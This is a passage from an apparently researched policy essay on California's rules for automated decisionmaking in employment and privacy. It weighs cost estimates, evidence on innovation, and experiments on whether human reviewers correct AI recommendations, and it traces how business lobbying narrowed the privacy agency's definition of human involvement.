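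The agency's board narrowed the draft in May 2025 under pressure from business groups, legislators and Newsom. Staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered, the Times of San Diego reported.

In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the draft rules on automated technology would cost businesses $835 million. California's privacy law covers an estimated 52,326 businesses, but the economists had no data on how many used automated technology in ways the draft would regulate, so they calculated the cost if a quarter, half or all of them did. They assumed that each affected business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810 per business. The $835 million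 is the average of these scenarios. Combining their lowest assumptions would give about $286 million, and their highest about $1.7 billion.

The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that 10% of covered businesses, or 5,233, would have to comply with the narrower rules. Its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* bases this share on the agency's "knowledge and expertise" and cites no survey. Multiplying 5,233 by the earlier average cost of $27,342 per business gives $143 million. The agency therefore seems to have assumed that businesses that still had to comply would pay as much as before, and that all the savings would come from exempting the rest.

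This also explains why the number of businesses covered by the rules fell by 90% but the estimated cost fell by only 83%. The 90% compares the 5,233 businesses still covered with all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law. The original cost estimate used the average of the three scenarios, about 30,500 businesses, and 5,233 is 83% below that.

Behnke and colleagues counted the developer time needed to build systems for notices, opt-outs and requests for information, but left out work that existing laws already required. They gave no separate figure for the staff who would hear appeals, the main expense in the efficiency argument. The fall from $834 million to $143 million therefore reflects what businesses saved on notices and software, and is very weak evidence of what human review would cost.

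The agency also did not put a dollar value on the benefits of the automated-decision rules. It estimated that the full package of regulations would bring $282 billion in benefits over ten years, at a cost of $4.8 billion. All of those benefits came from reducing businesses' losses to cybercrime, and the agency attributed them to cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. It mentioned other benefits, such as greater transparency and less discrimination, but said it could not quantify them. If the rules led a bank to correct a wrongly refused loan, the calculation would not include the customer's gain. Narrowing the rules looks like a pure saving because nobody estimated what people lost when 90% of businesses were no longer covered.

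National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported that the revisions would save businesses about $2.25 billion in the first year, or 64%. That figure covers the whole package, so it overstates the saving on automated decisions, which was $691 million, less than a third of the total. Cybersecurity audits had been the largest expense, at $2.0 billion of the original $3.5 billion. The agency reduced that amount partly by simplifying the audits, and partly by spreading them over three years and correcting its assumption about what businesses already did.

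CalChamber called the California Privacy Protection Agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and said that, even by that analysis, tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs before the end of the decade. The agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* does forecast 92,000 lost jobs in 2028 and 358,000 new ones in 2037, but both figures cover the whole package. Before the revisions, the forecast for the first year was 98,000 lost jobs. The revisions cut the first-year cost by almost two-thirds but the predicted job losses by only 6%, which makes the forecast hard to believe. CalChamber had good reason to distrust the analysis, but the job losses it cited come from the same analysis and shouldn't be relied on either.

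### Broad definitions and ordinary software

The innovation argument starts with how broadly the rules define the systems they cover. According to a law firm's account quoted by Webster, Senate Bill 7 covered any process that used machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output assisted or replaced human decisions and materially affected people. CalChamber said that this would include "even the simplest software used to manage employee schedules". A comment submitted to the California Privacy Protection Agency similarly warned that the agency's definition could cover nearly all automated processes, including inventory systems and software for tracking safety.

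This worry is reasonable. "Data analytics" could describe a spreadsheet that ranks sales staff by monthly totals, and a small shop might stop using it if doing so required sending notices and hearing appeals. But CalChamber's example goes too far. The bill exempted tools such as spam filters and antivirus software, and a program that only records who works on Tuesday produces no score or recommendation. A program that recommends whose hours to cut would fall under the definition, and the affected workers would probably want it covered.

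Narrow definitions have problems too. The comment to the agency recommended covering only systems that use machine learning to make final decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. That would exempt a fixed formula, however harsh its results. Amazon's warehouse software, for example, could have issued its productivity warnings without any machine learning. A definition based on the consequences for people would cover such a system but not the sales spreadsheet, unless a manager used the spreadsheet to fire someone. Crenshaw's preference for rules that focus on harm and treat all technologies alike is broadly consistent with this approach.

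A second version of the argument concerns software that might reduce discrimination. Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*, cite research suggesting that AI predictions are less biased than human ones, though they may still repeat biases in the data. They add that AI decisions are easier to audit, which could expose firms to more legal claims and discourage them from using the technology. An employer might then go back to managers who keep no record of why they preferred one candidate, which would make any bias harder for applicants to prove.

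This could happen, but only if the employer gives up the software instead of adding a reviewer, and only if the software really was less biased. Regulators can also write rules that reward testing. The privacy agency's first draft let employers skip the opt-out for hiring and for allocating work if they had evaluated the technology for accuracy and discrimination and put safeguards in place. An exception like this protects useful tools but removes some human authority, since applicants could no longer insist that a person decide.

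### Whether regulation reduces innovation

Lee and colleagues also ran the most direct test of the innovation argument, a survey of more than a thousand American managers in health care, transport and retail. They randomly assigned some of the managers to read about AI regulation. One group read about the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a general bill then before Congress. Others read about their own industry regulator's approach, existing law such as civil rights and liability rules, or California's privacy law. The managers then said how they would use AI and divide their budgets.

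Reading about the general bill led managers to plan on using AI in about 16% fewer business processes. Information about industry regulators had a smaller effect. Managers who read about regulation also moved money from training employees and buying AI products to planning their use of AI. Intentions to file patents rose in health care and fell in retail. Firms with revenue below $10 million reduced their planned use of AI the most.

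These findings give the opponents limited support. The managers reported only their intentions, and they did so in 2019, when AI was much less capable and firms had less to lose by avoiding it. None of the texts described a rule requiring a person to review decisions. The managers also came to take safety more seriously, so they may have given up some uses that a careful firm should avoid. The 16% therefore can't be read as a 16% loss of useful innovation.

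The result for small firms is odd because most firms below $10 million would have been exempt from the general bill. It applied to companies with annual receipts of at least $50 million or with personal information on more than a million consumers. If managers of small firms reacted to that bill, they were probably reacting more to the prospect of regulation than to any duty they would have had. Clear exemptions might reduce this effect.

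Studies of actual laws offer firmer evidence, but about different rules. Lee and colleagues report that earlier research on privacy regulation generally found slower adoption of technology and less innovation. Research on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, has found similar effects. Jia, Jin and Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021), found that investment in young European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones. Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared and that launches of new apps fell by half.

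These effects are large enough to make the innovation argument hard to dismiss as mere lobbying. But both studies measure the effect of the whole regulation, including its rules on consent, data storage and fines. The restriction on solely automated decisions is one article among 99, and most phone apps make no decisions about jobs or loans. A legislature that adopted only a human-decision requirement should expect a smaller effect, though these studies can't show how much smaller.

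The privacy agency predicted the opposite effect in its impact statement, which said that regulation "can be expected to induce innovation" because firms barred from an existing practice will look for alternatives. That is plausible for software that explains its outputs or helps reviewers find mistakes, and the patent result in health care is consistent with it. But the agency gave no figures, so its prediction deserves less weight than the evidence on the other side.

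### Competitors elsewhere

Encina said the costs of Senate Bill 7 would "adversely affect" a typical firm's competitiveness, but it did not estimate lost sales. The privacy agency's statement is better evidence, since a regulator has little reason to exaggerate the harm its rules do. The agency accepted that its regulations would make it more expensive for Californian businesses to compete with those in other states. It expected the loss of revenue to be small, but said some customers might switch to companies outside the state.

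How much a rule hurts a firm depends on whether its competitors escape it. California's privacy law applies to businesses that trade in Californians' personal information, so a lender in Nevada with enough customers in California has the same duties as one in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles lender is at a disadvantage only if it competes for customers in another state, such as Texas, and applies its Californian procedures there too. A law on dismissals, by contrast, makes it more expensive to employ people in California. A company could respond by moving a call centre to Arizona, but it would struggle to move a warehouse that has to deliver to Los Angeles the same day.

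The argument is more convincing for small firms. Crenshaw said that differing state laws can harm them disproportionately, because they may lack the money to build a compliance system for each state. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Spending $27,342, the average in the agency's original estimate, would take 2.7% of revenue at a firm with $1 million in sales and 0.03% at one with $100 million. The agency expected the whole package to cost a small business up to $38,225 at first, compared with $65,312 for a typical business, but the difference in their revenues is probably much larger.

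Crenshaw proposed either a national privacy standard or exemptions for small businesses in state laws. Exemptions would relieve the burden on small firms without weakening the rules for Amazon, so concern for small firms cannot by itself justify opposing a requirement for large ones. But exemptions would leave the employees of small firms unprotected, and opponents would still object to the cost and definitions.

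Complying with different laws also costs less when their requirements overlap. Behnke and colleagues expected businesses that already complied with Colorado's or Europe's rules to spend less in California. The final Californian regulations let a business reuse a risk assessment prepared for another state if it adds whatever is missing. The main expense comes from laws that conflict or define the same system differently. So far, state laws have not visibly stopped small firms from adopting AI. Crenshaw cited a 2024 US Chamber survey in which 40% of small businesses regularly used AI, nearly twice the share a year earlier, though adoption might have grown faster without the laws.

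### Predictable rules as a help to business

Some critics reject the idea that regulation and innovation conflict. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls it a political narrative. It points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and about fifteen months later was lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision. Such reversals are a good reason to ask companies for evidence of the costs they claim, but the studies of the GDPR suggest that some of those costs are real.

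A more substantial reply is that businesses need rules to invest. Berjon made this case in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* (September 2026), which opposes much of the European Commission's plan to simplify its data laws. He argues that companies and customers do more business when they can rely on clear protections and predictable enforcement. Without these, large established firms have the advantage because they can treat legal uncertainty as "a cost of doing business". He therefore expects several of the proposed changes to hurt smaller European companies, because they would have to find out what the new wording meant. He also cites the Commission's estimate that all its simplification packages together would save less than €12 billion a year in administrative costs, about 0.07% of the EU's economic output.

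Berjon argues from how markets work and does not measure how much investment predictable rules attract. Research by Goldfarb and Tucker, cited by Lee and colleagues, supports part of his argument. It found that too little privacy protection can make consumers reluctant to take part in markets where their data are vulnerable. By the same reasoning, people might apply for more loans online if they trusted that a person would correct a mistaken refusal.

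Predictability is a reason to prefer clear rules to vague ones, but not strict rules to lenient ones. A law that clearly allowed employers to dismiss workers by software would be as predictable as one that clearly banned it. Business groups dislike vague requirements too. If a law requires "meaningful" review without defining the word, a large employer can pay lawyers to interpret it, while a small one may overspend on review or stop using the software. The law could reduce this uncertainty by stating which decisions need review, how much the reviewer must examine and which firms are exempt, although this would also show employers the least they could do to comply.

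## Whether human reviewers correct machine decisions

The accuracy argument for human review depends on reviewers catching the software's mistakes. The most damaging evidence against that argument comes from academics who have no stake in the industry and distrust the software at least as much as the campaigners do.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills, court rulings and official guides that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. These policies rarely cited evidence that people could provide this oversight, and Green concluded that most research suggested people could not.

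A ban on sole reliance changes nothing in courts or child welfare offices, where an official already makes the final decision. Officials can use their discretion to correct errors, but they often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges who received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial frequently overrode recommendations to release them. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven documents defined "meaningful" input precisely enough for anyone to check whether an official had provided it.

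Green also objects that these rules make poor software look safe. Austria's public employment service said its algorithm for sorting job seekers was objective and precise. When critics attacked the algorithm, the service said it was only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

Green also cites evidence that reviewers in a real public agency can correct software, even if most research suggests that they usually don't. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, an algorithm predicts which children are likely to be removed from their homes, and child welfare staff use the score to decide which reports to investigate. An evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

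### Why reviewers defer to software

Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and examine the case less closely themselves. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system gave no alert, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites a study in which London police officers using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in its rules on human oversight, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*.

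Workload is one reason reviewers fail to correct machine decisions. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are effectively automated because the people in them only rubber-stamp the output. He cites the EU border agency's estimate that a guard has 12 seconds on average to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. Facebook's moderators had only a few seconds for each post. A reviewer with 12 seconds cannot look into why a computer flagged a passenger, so she can do little except agree.

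More time helps only if reviewers have a reason to use it. If software is right 19 times out of 20, most checks find no error. Reviewers will also probably have to explain themselves only when they disagree with the software. Green adds that organisations usually adopt software because it outperforms their staff in some way, and then ask the same staff to check it. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

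Rules requiring a human operator to be present face a similar problem. According to research that Wagner cites, a person in a self-driving car needs about ten seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 to regain adequate control. Someone sitting in the cab of a driverless lorry could therefore deal with a slow failure but not with a child running into the road.

Reviewers also need information that the software does not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, so operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They wrongly concluded that too much water was flowing and overrode the automatic safety system, shutting off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted,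 and newspapers blamed human error. Poor information can lead people to reject correct outputs as well as to accept incorrect ones.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a system that transcribes recorded job interviews and rates each applicant's fit from 0 to 100 percent. A recruiter who sees only a score of 40 cannot tell whether the applicant answered badly or the software transcribed the answers incorrectly. To find out, the recruiter would have to watch the recording, which takes up the time the employer bought the software to save.

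Elish considers the operators at Three Mile Island a moral crumple zone, because they took blame that also belonged to the control room's designers and to managers who had ignored a recurring fault in the filters. Wagner draws a similar lesson from border searches, where no rule makes an algorithm's developers liable for a search it in effect ordered. The officer is personally liable instead, so the officer's review protects the organisation more than the traveller.

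### Experiments on people working with AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI system did it alone, and how well they did it together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

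On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where people were better, adding the AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with people alone.

One set of experiments in the analysis shows the difference clearly, because the AI was equally accurate on two tasks.

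| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Involving people raised the error rate from 27% to 31% in judging hotel reviews but cut it from 27% to 10% in identifying birds. In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found that showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average.

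The 0.23 figure is slightly misleading for a legislator because it compares people working with AI against whichever of the two does better alone. A human-decision requirement adds a person to a system that would otherwise decide alone, so the relevant comparison is with the AI alone. By that standard, adding a person improved results where people were better than the AI at the task and worsened them where they were worse.

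These experiments are partly out of date. AI has improved enormously since June 2023, so it probably now does better than people on many tasks where it once did worse. But an employer's scoring tool may be much weaker than the best current models, and the only way to know whether it does better than the reviewers is to test both on the same decisions.

### Reviewers in hiring and lending

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States, recruited online, to choose candidates for jobs such as nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and the fifth was plainly unqualified. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations supposedly made by an AI system. The researchers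 had biased these recommendations by set amounts.

For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice favoured the white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. The researchers also tested a milder bias, based on how real language models had ranked CVs. With this bias, the AI favoured white candidates for these jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices a great deal in some conditions.

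The participants were not professional recruiters choosing future colleagues, and they faced no consequences for a bad choice. The design also made the AI's bias hard to catch. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so no single shortlist was clearly wrong, and the bias showed up only across many shortlists. Even a careful reviewer who looks at one case at a time might never notice it. Regular statistics on whom the software recommends would be a better way to find this kind of discrimination.

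Professionals did not do much better. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had added up numbers or how much the applicant had paid back in a lending game. About a third had no AI, another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

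The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, but participants were as likely to follow its advice as the fair AI's. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country. In follow-up interviews and workshops, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI.

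The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, concluded from this experiment that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. But the experiment does not show that reviewers obey software, because people who ignored all the advice would also follow good and bad advice equally often. The Lab's earlier account of the same research said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (EU Policy Lab, 2024). People in Wilson and colleagues' experiment followed biased advice closely, while those in the European one seem to have relied more on their own preferences. Neither group reliably told good advice from bad, which is a reviewer's job.

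*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of gender bias in recruiting, reports more encouraging results. On its measure of gender fairness, where a higher score is fairer, AI recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score was 0.791 after recruiters reviewed the recommendations, and 0.813 when recruiters searched for candidates without AI. Review therefore closed about four-fifths of the gap between the software and the recruiters. Scores were highest when recruiters looked at the AI's suggestions and then also searched by hand. The scores do not show whether the recruiters found better candidates.

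### When review reduces the number of errors

Whether a reviewer helps depends on how often the system is wrong, what share of its errors she corrects, and what share of its correct outputs she wrongly overturns. Call these *e*, *c* and *w*. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first part is the errors she misses, and the second is the new errors she introduces. Review reduces the total if she corrects more errors than she introduces, that is, if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*.

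Suppose a reviewer corrects half of a system's errors and overturns 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens when she checks 10,000 decisions from systems of different quality.

| System's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| 5% | 500 | 250 | 475 | 725 |
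| 1% | 100 | 50 | 495 | 545 |

The same reviewer reduces errors by almost a third when the system is wrong 20% of the time, but makes them more than five times as common when it is wrong 1% of the time. At an error rate of about 9%, she introduces as many errors as she corrects. If she overturned only 1% of correct outputs, that point would fall to about 2%. Review becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as software improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to wrongly overturn.

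A reviewer who approves every machine decision leaves the error rate unchanged. By that measure, approving everything is better than overruling carelessly, but it costs money and gives people false confidence.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Suppose every one of the 10,000 decisions is a recommendation to dismiss a worker, and 5% of them are wrong. The reviewer saves 250 workers from wrongful dismissal and keeps 475 whom the employer had good reason to dismiss. Anyone who thinks a wrongful dismissal is at least twice as bad as keeping an unsatisfactory worker should want the review, even though it increases the total number of errors. This is a good reason to concentrate review on decisions that harm the person they affect. An employer may weigh the two mistakes differently, since keeping an unsatisfactory worker mostly hurts the employer.

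### The accuracy argument at its strongest

Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, gives opponents of human-decision requirements some of their best evidence. In the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

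The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians without reference materials got only 22% of the very hard cases right. The same article cites TechCrunch's objection that hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams. The comparison with these physicians therefore probably exaggerates MAI-DxO's advantage over ordinary hospital care. EconoTimes noted in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) that the simulation did not establish what would happen to real patients.

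Even so, an advantage of 47 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and the emergency cases show that it extends beyond rare diseases. If similar results held in hospitals, a rule that let a generalist overrule the system freely could harm patients.

But the study compares AI with physicians and does not test physicians reviewing AI. A physician who would find the right diagnosis in only 36% of cases might still notice that a proposed diagnosis conflicts with a test result. MAI-DxO was wrong in 17% of the very hard cases, so to avoid lowering accuracy, she would need to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to overturn a right one. Correcting a diagnosis also requires finding the right one, which is harder than rejecting the wrong one. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that she would probably fail, since people tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better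 than they were. Only an experiment with physicians could settle the question.

The result is also weak evidence about dismissals. Doctors can often confirm later whether a diagnosis was right, but whether a worker deserves to lose her job depends partly on what the employer considers fair. Nobody can measure a system's accuracy at 83% on that question unless people first agree on which dismissals are deserved.

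### Two opposite conclusions

A business group can use these findings to argue for dropping the requirement for human review. It can say that employers are paying reviewers who approve nearly everything, or that reviewers who overrule the software badly leave workers and patients worse off and a junior employee to take the blame. This argument suits a norm antipreneur because a trade association can accept that unchecked algorithms treat some people unjustly and still say that a reviewer would not help those people.

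Green looks at much the same evidence and rejects that conclusion. He wants government agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to show by experiment that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. He would have people decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. Wagner would extend the legal limits on full automation to quasi-automated systems, so that a company could not escape them by adding a token reviewer. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, also favour more regulation, including further impact assessments.

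Green only partly agrees with the campaigners. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let a well-tested algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. His proposal would be stricter than Senate Bill 947 for some software and more lenient for other software.

The evidence is strongest against requirements that a company can meet with a quick signature. It supports dropping human review only where tests show that the software outperforms the available reviewers and that they are usually wrong when they overrule it. Even then, accuracy is not enough for people who want a human decision for reasons of dignity or accountability. Stronger rules that give reviewers only a little more time and authority may also fall short, because participants in the hiring experiments did badly even with information about the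 applicants and complete freedom to disagree.

Lobbying can also affect the evidence on human review. If opponents persuade a legislature to remove a bill's standards for how much time and information reviewers get, reviewers will probably catch fewer errors, and opponents can later cite the poor results as proof that human review does not work. Anyone who evaluates such a law should therefore check whether it gave reviewers enough time and information before concluding that review itself is ineffective.

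### What better review would need

Reviewers need enough time to examine the case, which the border guards and moderators lacked. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' experiment had about a minute for each qualified candidate, a limit chosen to match real recruiters', and they copied the AI's bias almost exactly. None of these studies compared short reviews with long ones, so the evidence does not support any particular minimum review time.

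The case for independent evidence is stronger. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Deciding first forces them to form a view from the facts of the case. The high fairness scores of recruiters who continued searching by hand are consistent with this. Senate Bill 947's requirement to use information from outside the system could help in the same way, but a supervisor who reads the software's score first may look only for facts that support it. Explanations of the output are a poor substitute, because in studies Green cites they made people trust incorrect recommendations more.

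Reviewers can't correct a machine's decisions without the authority to overturn them, as Ibrahim Diallo's manager found when the company's computers locked Diallo out. Wagner adds that reviewers should use this authority regularly, since one who almost never disagrees is probably a rubber stamp. But reviewers with authority can still make bad decisions, as the American judges showed. They do best when they have relevant knowledge that the software lacks. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues that human judgement is indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. A lender could send those to experienced staff and let software decide the clear ones. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise suggest giving people and AI the tasks each does better, but only three of their 106 experiments tried this, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

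Employers and agencies should also measure how often reviewers override the software, and Green would have agencies check those figures for racial disparities. An override rate near zero is suspicious if the software makes many mistakes, but appropriate if it is almost always right. Requiring a minimum number of overrides would push reviewers to reverse correct decisions. California's privacy regulator has instead defined what counts as human involvement.

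For yes-or-no decisions, the most useful figure is the share of overrides that turn out to be right. If that share is above half, review reduces the total number of errors. In the table, it is 53% for the system that is wrong 10% of the time and 34% for the system that is wrong 5% of the time. Calculating it requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult for dismissals because nobody sees how a dismissed worker would have performed. An employer could instead mix past cases that a careful investigation has already settled into reviewers' ordinary work, and count the errors they catch and the correct decisions they overturn.

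## How business opposition changed California's rules

After months of complaints from business groups, California's privacy regulator wrote its definition of human involvement while narrowing its rules on automated decisions. The timing does not show that the complaints caused the changes. Complaints and revisions will often coincide, because trade associations object to most rules that affect their members and officials revise most drafts.

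A claim that business opposition changed a rule is more convincing if the change came after the demand, its wording resembles what opponents asked for, the drafters gave the objection as a reason, and rival explanations, such as the limits of a regulator's powers or a governor's own opinions, fit the evidence less well. Similar wording matters because drafters can narrow a rule in many ways and are unlikely to choose the one opponents wanted by accident. Demands that officials refused also count, because any lobby looks powerful if one lists only its successes.

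### The privacy agency's first definition

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) first defined automated decisionmaking technology broadly. Under the CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024), the term covered any technology that processed personal information and used computation to "execute a decision, replace human decisionmaking, or substantially facilitate human decisionmaking". Software substantially facilitated a decision if its output was a "key factor" in a person's choice. An employer who gave a performance score great weight when dismissing someone would have come under the rules, even if a manager had thought hard about the case.

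The agency formally proposed the rules on 22 November 2024 and took comments until 19 February 2025. In *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), dated 18 February, CalChamber asked the agency to limit opt-outs to significant decisions "made without human involvement". It cited a dictionary definition of "automated" to argue that a decision is not automated if a person can overturn it, and that software which only supports a decision does not make one. Its example was a program that spots missing parts of a benefits application so that a case manager can ask for them. The example is a weak objection to the draft because a note about a missing form would rarely be a key factor in deciding whether somebody qualifies.

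CalChamber also complained that five unelected board members were adopting policies that the legislature had dropped or Newsom had vetoed. It wanted the agency to defer to elected representatives. The next day, some members of the California Legislature sent the board their own concerns in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), which mentioned the many AI bills they had considered in 2024. On 23 April, Newsom urged the agency to scale back its proposals in what KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He’s on Big Tech’s Side* called an "unusual letter". The law firm Fisher Phillips reported his concern that the rules could stifle innovation and drive AI companies out of the state.

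Businesses and their representatives submitted 90% of the comments on the draft rules before the agency held listening sessions around the state, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist. In April 2025 a coalition of nearly 30 unions, digital rights organisations and privacy groups urged the agency to hold firm. In an open letter published by the privacy group EPIC (2025), the coalition argued that the agency had "proper democratic authority" to protect Californians and should use it.

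### What the agency changed

By 1 May the agency had a narrower draft. EPIC urged the board to restore the earlier text, blaming the changes on "immense pressure" from the technology industry, some legislators and Newsom. The agency published the revision on 9 May and adopted it on 24 July without further substantive changes.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the final rules let people opt out only where technology will "replace or substantially replace human decision-making". A system substantially replaces a human decision when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. *SB 947 (McNerney) Employment* (2026), a letter from the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, sets out the three conditions for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with other information relevant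 to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions are sensible, but the rules do not require a business to meet them. If its reviewers meet them, its software no longer counts as automated decisionmaking technology, and the business owes people no notice, opt-out or appeal under these provisions. Otherwise, the business may still let the software decide, as long as it gives notice and offers an opt-out or an appeal. Under the first draft, a worker whose manager carefully considered an influential score would still have had those rights.

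### Why the agency changed it

The timing and wording of the changes suggest business influence. In February, CalChamber asked for a rule limited to decisions "made without human involvement", and in May the California Privacy Protection Agency made the rule's coverage depend on human involvement. Other edits match the chamber's requests. The agency says it deleted its definition of artificial intelligence and removed the provisions on profiling for behavioural advertising. It also made optional the policies and training meant to ensure that automated technology works as intended and does not discriminate.

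CalChamber still lost on several points. It wanted the ability to overturn a decision to count, alone, as human involvement, but the final rules require someone to analyse the case. It wanted to remove every disclosure that businesses would have to make without being asked, but the rules still require notices before use. It also denied that the law created a separate right to opt out of automated decisions, but the agency kept one. When the board approved the rules, CalChamber complained that requests from Newsom and some two dozen legislators had "fallen on deaf ears". That complaint is hard to reconcile with the new definition, but it does reflect how much of the original structure remained.

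The agency's final statement attributes the changes to "public comments and further consideration", which could describe almost any revision, and the comments came from both sides. The Business Software Alliance cites a more specific account in an appendix. The agency reportedly wanted to focus on use without human involvement, which it considered riskier, and to balance consumer protection with simpler implementation for businesses. It also considered the objection that employers could escape the rules by keeping a nominal reviewer, but declined to broaden the definition, partly for reasons that businesses had urged.

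The most serious rival explanation is that the board may have narrowed the definition to avoid losing a lawsuit, even if it liked the broad version. Proposition 24, the 2020 ballot measure that created the agency, gave it power over privacy, and California courts can strike down a regulation that goes beyond the law behind it. This explanation partly overlaps with lobbying, because CalChamber set out the legal case against the draft and warned that the rules were open to challenge.

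Some of the doubts also came from inside the agency. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had worked on the text of Proposition 24, said in November 2024 that automated decisionmaking "is just a tool" and does not inherently affect privacy. He said this three months before CalChamber's comment, although businesses had commented heavily on earlier drafts. Newsom had already called for a "measured approach" to AI in 2023. His letter reached the board only eight days before EPIC criticised the revised draft, so it was probably too late to be the main cause of the changes.

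The first draft was also unclear about which tools it covered. It excluded calculators and spellcheckers only if they did not "substantially facilitate" a human decision, so a business had to work out whether the rules applied to its calculator. The agency could have fixed this with a clearer list of exemptions instead of excluding every decision with adequate human involvement.

Business pressure probably helped to narrow the definition, but the evidence does not show how much of the change was due to CalChamber, the legislators, Newsom or doubts that board members already had. Mactaggart voted for the result but told colleagues that "nothing is written in stone".

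### The first No Robo Bosses Act

Meanwhile, the legislature was working on Senate Bill 7, which went further than the privacy rules by restricting how employers could make certain decisions. Opponents won concessions before the bill reached Newsom. Earlier versions included a right of appeal, but the final text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), does not. The CalChamber coalition still warned that "even with recent amendments" the bill would discourage employers from using helpful software, according to Hickey's *SB 7 (McNerney)* (2025), an Assembly floor analysis.

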